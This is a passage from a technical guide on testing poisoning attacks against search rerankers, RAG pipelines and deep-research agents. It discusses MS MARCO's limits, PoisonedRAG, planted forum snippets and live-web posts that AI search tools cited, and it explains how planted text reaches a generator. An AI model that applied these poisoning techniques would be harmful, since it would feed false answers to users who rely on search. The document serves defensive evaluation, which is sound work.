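The reranker alone had lowered the top-10 rate by 11.4 points, but the adaptive attack regained 6.2 of them, more than half. With BM25 added, the attack regained only a quarter of the loss, probably because one passage had to score well under three different methods. Qian adapted the attack only to the smallest of the study's three rerankers, so the results don't show how well the larger ones would resist an attack adapted to them.

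The two results for GuardRAG show how much the choice of adaptive attack matters. Splitting five poisoned passages into groups of three and two had little effect, and the attack succeeded 6% of the time. When the attacker wrote 15 passages and used feedback from the defence to choose the best five, the success rate rose to 23%. Searching over the wording itself, instead of choosing among finished passages, might raise it further. ProGRank's low rate is encouraging, but a different attack could raise it too.

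### The order of results in a report

1. Give the clean quality with and without the defence first, on the same queries and at the same setting as the attack results. The defence is of little use if this comparison already rules it out. Include the time per query.
2. Report the static attack next, with the undefended success rate beside it and at least one fluent attack, such as CRAFT or SilentRetrieval. Include a copied query as the simple baseline.
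3. Report the adaptive attack separately, with the objective, the computing time and the number of calls to the defended system. If nobody has run one, state that the defence has passed only static tests.
4. Finish with false alarms, at the same threshold as the detection rates. Give the percentage and the count on the full collection or on a day's queries, and include difficult clean cases, such as tables for a perplexity filter or several honest passages that agree for a group filter.

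## Judging what an MS MARCO result says about deployed search

An MS MARCO test measures how a model ranks attacked text in a fixed collection of short passages. Deployed search differs in many ways, some of which help the attacker and some the operator, so no single correction can convert an attack's success rate on the benchmark into its rate in deployment. But a tester can usually work out whether each difference would raise or lower that rate.

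### What the benchmark leaves out

Much of the evidence comes from two studies. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, simulated planted comments on web pages that AI research agents read. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted articles on the live web and checked whether ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, cited them.

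MS MARCO has no long pages, which makes attacks look somewhat easier. One added sentence is a large part of a 56-word passage but a tiny part of a forum thread. When Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, the agents that retrieved a thread named the attacker's invented product or business in 30% to 53% of their reports. When they added only 13 words to a short search snippet, with the same number of poisoned pages, the range was 42% to 62%. But a long page can also help the attacker if it already ranks well for many queries, because a new comment benefits from that rank, whereas an MS MARCO passage is ranked only on its own text.

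The benchmark also makes attacks look easier because it lacks links, site histories and user ratings, so a passage by an unknown author competes on equal terms with everyone else's. Liu and colleagues wrote five matched pairs of articles about little-known places. They put one article of each pair on a site that the AI tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The first citation or planted detail always came from the often-cited site. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles before any tool used one, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. But attackers can benefit from a site's reputation by posting there, and between six and ten of each tool's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish.

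Passages injected into a benchmark don't go through a spam filter, so the results overstate how well an attack would work on deployed search. How much they overstate it depends on the text, since a perplexity filter catches most passages made by gradient search but few fluent ones. Such a filter would remove honest posts more often than the comments that Zhang and colleagues planted, because snippets containing those comments were slightly easier for GPT-2 to predict than ordinary forum text. Neither 2026 study measured how many planted posts a search company's own filters would stop.

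A fixed index makes attacks look easier because the tester can add a passage and query it immediately. On the live web, the tools that cited the Fudan posts took between one day and more than five days to do so. Such delays rule out attacks that need many checks in a row. PRADA tries up to 20 word swaps one after another, which would take up to 20 days at one day per check, and competing pages would change in the meantime. Cleaning up after an attack is also harder on the live web. Liu and colleagues deleted all their posts after day 11, but the chatbot Doubao still cited some of them on each of the last four days of the test.

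MS MARCO's old queries, by contrast, make attacks look harder. They date from 2018 or earlier, and most concern subjects that many web pages already covered. Few pages mention a new product name or news event, so a planted page has little to outrank.

Finally, most MS MARCO tests attack one model at a time, so their results don't cover the stages that come before and after that model in a deployed system.

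### Models trained on the test collection

Many victim models have trained on MS MARCO, so a result on it may understate how easy they are to attack on unfamiliar data. A retriever usually ranks best on the kind of data it learned from, which means the attacker has to outscore well-ranked passages. The 2026 poisoning tests by Li and colleagues fit this explanation. Seven of the eight retrievers had their lowest attack success rate on MS MARCO, and the eighth, GTE, resisted the attack completely. The collections also differ in their texts and queries, so these tests don't show how much of the gap comes from training.

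Shared training data may help black-box attacks succeed on MS MARCO. CRAFT's edits lost little of their effect when the victim was another cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, but much more when it was a different type of model. An attacker who practises on a public MS MARCO model may therefore be less successful against a company's own reranker than in benchmark tests.

A tester should add at least two kinds of collection. The first is Natural Questions, which uses Wikipedia text that anyone can edit. Its questions have short answers, so a tester can easily check whether an attack changed a RAG system's answer. The second is a specialist collection from BEIR, a suite of 18 retrieval datasets for testing models outside their training domain. Zhong and colleagues tested transfer on BEIR's financial, medical and scientific collections. The financial collection has 57,000 passages, which is closer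 to the size of many companies' document stores than MS MARCO is.

Developers often train newer retrievers on Natural Questions and parts of BEIR as well, so the tester should check the developer's list of training data and choose at least one collection that isn't on it. If the developer doesn't disclose the list, a few hundred of the operator's own documents and queries are a better test than another public dataset.

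### Following a passage to the answer

In a RAG system, a planted passage has to get through several steps. The retriever must return it, the reranker must place it high enough to fit in the language model's context, and the model must then change its answer. If $R$, $C$ and $A$ stand for these three events, the success rate is

$$P(A)=P(R)\cdot P(C\mid R)\cdot P(A\mid C)$$

Suppose the retriever returns 60 of 100 planted passages, 30 of those make it into the context, and 15 of those change the answer. The attack succeeds on 15% of the questions, even though at least half of the passages get through each stage.

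Multiplying the rates works only when each rate is measured on the passages that survived the previous step, which is rarely true of rates from separate papers. The same edit can also help or hurt a passage at several stages, so multiplying published rates can give an answer that is too high or too low.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested an early attack on RAG systems with a retriever and a language model but no reranker. The attacker picks a question and a false answer. A language model writes about 30 words that support the false answer, and the attacker checks that a model reading only those words gives that answer. In the black-box version, the attacker then puts the question in front of the text so that the retriever will return the passage. The white-box version uses HotFlip to optimize that opening.

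For each question, the researchers planted five such texts and the retriever returned five passages. The black-box attack on MS MARCO produced the false answer for 91 of 100 questions, with Contriever as the retriever and Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. The table compares it with simpler attacks on the same collection.

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved passages | False answer given |
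|---|---|---|
| Copied question | 100% | 2% |
| Optimized tokens, by the method of Zhong and colleagues | 97% | 3% |
| False statement | 36% | 57% |
| Instruction that includes the question | 75% | 71% |
| Question and false statement (PoisonedRAG) | 89% | 91% |

The optimized tokens filled nearly all of the context but changed almost none of the answers, so an appearance rate near 100% is not evidence that an attack can control what a RAG system answers. When the retriever was fine-tuned on MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG's texts made up 91% of the retrieved passages, so the fine-tuning gave no protection at the retrieval step.

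The 91% success rate comes from a set-up that favors the attacker, in which planted texts made up four or five of the five retrieved passages on average. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when more of the retrieved passages are planted than contain the correct answer. The false statement alone succeeded with an average of fewer than two planted texts among the five passages, but this doesn't refute the objection, because the other passages may not have contained the correct answer. A tester should repeat the attack with one planted text and at least two retrieved passages that answer the question correctly.

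### Which injections reach the generator

*Can It Reach the Generator?*, by Yin and colleagues, tests seven attacks on a complete product-search system. BM25 or a dense retriever selects ten products, and a Qwen3-8B reranker passes the best five to a generator, also Qwen3-8B, which recommends three. The researchers edited the text of a product that originally ranked tenth, rebuilt the index and reran the whole system. For comparison, they tested the older method, which skips retrieval and places the edited text directly among the candidates.

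The table gives averages over the two retrievers, with 200 queries for each. The rates are cumulative, so every column counts all the edited products.

| Attack | Retrieved | Among the generator's five | Recommended | Recommended when the test skips retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| CORE, review style | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
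| CORE, reasoning style | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Three gradient-based attacks, average | 74.9% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

(TAP and CORE use a language model to revise the added text over several rounds, guided by the target system's output.)

The fixed instruction is retrieved 59% of the time. Once retrieved, it has a 35% chance of being among the five items given to the generator, and from there a 72% chance of being recommended. Skipping retrieval would have tripled its apparent success. But leaving out a stage doesn't always overstate an attack's success. CORE's reasoning style did slightly better in the full system because its text repeats the query, which helps the retriever find it.

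Yin and colleagues write that the gradient-based attacks fail before they reach the generator. Retrieval explains only a small part of this failure, since the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time even when the test skipped retrieval. The attacks optimize their text to influence the generator's output, and the reranker seldom passes that text on to the generator.

These results come from product descriptions and a single language model, so the percentages may not hold for MS MARCO. All the targets already ranked tenth, and a lower-ranked product would have to rise further. Yin and colleagues also point out that real shops use ratings and sales figures, which attackers cannot easily forge, so even the full test may overstate the risk.

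The attacks that survived were easy to detect in one test. A small detector trained on examples from 104 queries recognized all seven attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 3%, when half the products carried an attack. But it had trained on the same seven attacks, and if only one product in a thousand carried an attack, it would raise nearly 30 false alarms for each real attack.

### Thirteen words on a page that agents often read

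Deep-research agents run many web searches for one question and write a report with sources. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested three open-source agents on 176 questions about eleven topics, including restaurants, dating apps and how to cancel a cable contract. The agents searched Google through a commercial service and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini.

For each agent and topic, the researchers found the user-editable page that the agent retrieved most often. Whenever the agent retrieved that page again, their software added to the page's search snippet about 13 words recommending something that doesn't exist. One example praised an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. The experiment was a simulation, and nobody posted the text on the web.

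| Agent | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports that named the invented entity, among those runs | Reports that named it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% covers only the runs that retrieved the page. Over all runs, the range is 22% to 37%. (The abstract calls the headline figures citation rates, but the results table shows that they are the rates at which reports named the entity.)

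Results varied widely by topic. Among reports from runs that retrieved the relevant page, 45% to 100% mentioned the invented roadside-assistance company, but at most 30% mentioned the invented cryptocurrency. For two topics on food supplements, the agents hardly ever retrieved the chosen page. Another test used a more varied set of 460 questions from supplement forums, and 10% of all reports recommended an invented compound.

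In a real attack, unlike in the simulation, moderators may delete the comment, the search engine has to index it, and the snippet has to include the planted words. If half of such comments stayed up and half of their snippets included those words, STORM's 37% would fall to about 9%. Agents that read whole pages can see the planted words even when the snippet omits them. In the test with full Reddit threads, which poisoned three pages per topic instead of one, 18% to 31% of all reports named the invented entity.

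Attacking commercial agents would have meant posting false text on the live web, so the researchers only counted the agents' citations instead. User-editable sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, so the two products may differ a lot in their exposure to such attacks.

Blocking such sites stops the attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that it also makes the reports worse, but the reports' automatic score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They consider that score insensitive to the loss of first-hand advice, so human readers would have to judge how much worse the reports are.

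### An invented concept on the live web

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University published 27 articles about three topics on nine live websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, the topics were a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and a fictional keyboard. The researchers then asked ten AI search tools five questions about each topic every day for a week.

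| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers with a citation, from each tool's first citation onward | Answers with a citation, all tools and days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | about 37% |
| Opinion question | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | about 5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | about 9% |

(The last column divides the citations by the 350 answers planned for each topic. A few answers are missing, so the true rates are slightly higher.)

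Across the three topics, 176 of 1,004 answers cited a post and 75 repeated a planted detail. An answer can cite a page without using its content. Perplexity, for example, cited the posts about the invented concept in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail from them.

The result for the invented concept is the least surprising of the three, since the posts were the only source on the subject and the tools didn't have to pick them over better pages. The keyboard was also invented, but its rate was lower, probably because a tool can answer a question about which keyboard to buy with pages about real ones. The researchers caution that the topic, the amount of competition and the type of question all changed together.

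The finding for new concepts held up in a larger test. The researchers published posts on ten more invented topics, and for nine, answers cited a post or repeated a planted detail. Of 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post. The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to promote a fictional research topic. The company delivered 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one and repeated its planted details. One purchase can't give a success rate, but it shows that a cheap service can work.

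Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes an earlier case. In 2024, a team in Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of an invented skin condition called "bixonimania." Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real. The papers referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, so a human reader could easily have spotted the hoax.

### What search companies' policies change

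On May 15, 2026, after the Fudan tests, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate generated answers in its search results. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reports that a spam update in June enforces the policy, but that Google hasn't explained how it will detect violations. Detection is hard because a planted recommendation can look just like an honest one. It's also unclear what counts as manipulation, since companies have legitimate reasons to seek mentions on the sites that AI tools read.

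A policy may deter marketing companies that depend on Google, but testers cannot get a detection rate from it. Repeating the Fudan experiment with the same tools and similar topics would show whether citation rates have fallen since May. However, a fall could have causes other than the policy, such as a new model or a change in how the tools select sites.

### Whether the benchmark overstates the danger

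There are strong reasons to think benchmark attacks overstate the danger of optimized text. Gradient search needs the model's weights, often produces text that a simple filter can catch, and rarely changed an answer in the tests above. Fixed instructions lose most of their effect when the retriever has to find them. A high success rate for either method on MS MARCO is weak evidence that someone could manipulate a web search engine in the same way.

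A low success rate for optimized passages on MS MARCO does not show that deployed search is safe. The Cornell and Fudan attacks used ordinary sentences, which need no gradients, surrogate model or access to the ranking system. They relied on pages and sites that search systems already favored, an advantage that MS MARCO cannot represent. For web search with generated answers, plain planted text is the more pressing threat, and the low rate on MS MARCO is no evidence that it would fail.

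Plain text worked best when nothing competed with it or when the user wanted a list of suggestions, which can easily include one more name. In the Fudan test, when posts addressed a question that people already debated, only about 5% of answers cited them. None of these studies shows that a single planted comment can reliably replace a well-documented fact.

The benchmark is closer to real conditions for a company that runs a publicly available retriever model over an internal wiki or a support forum. Such a system may have no link or reputation signals, it may index new text within minutes, and an attacker can download the same retriever. The company should take an MS MARCO result seriously and repeat the attack on its own documents. It should also test adding a plain sentence to a page that already ranks well. If that sentence changes as many answers as the optimized passage does, filtering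 out strange text will not remove the main risk.
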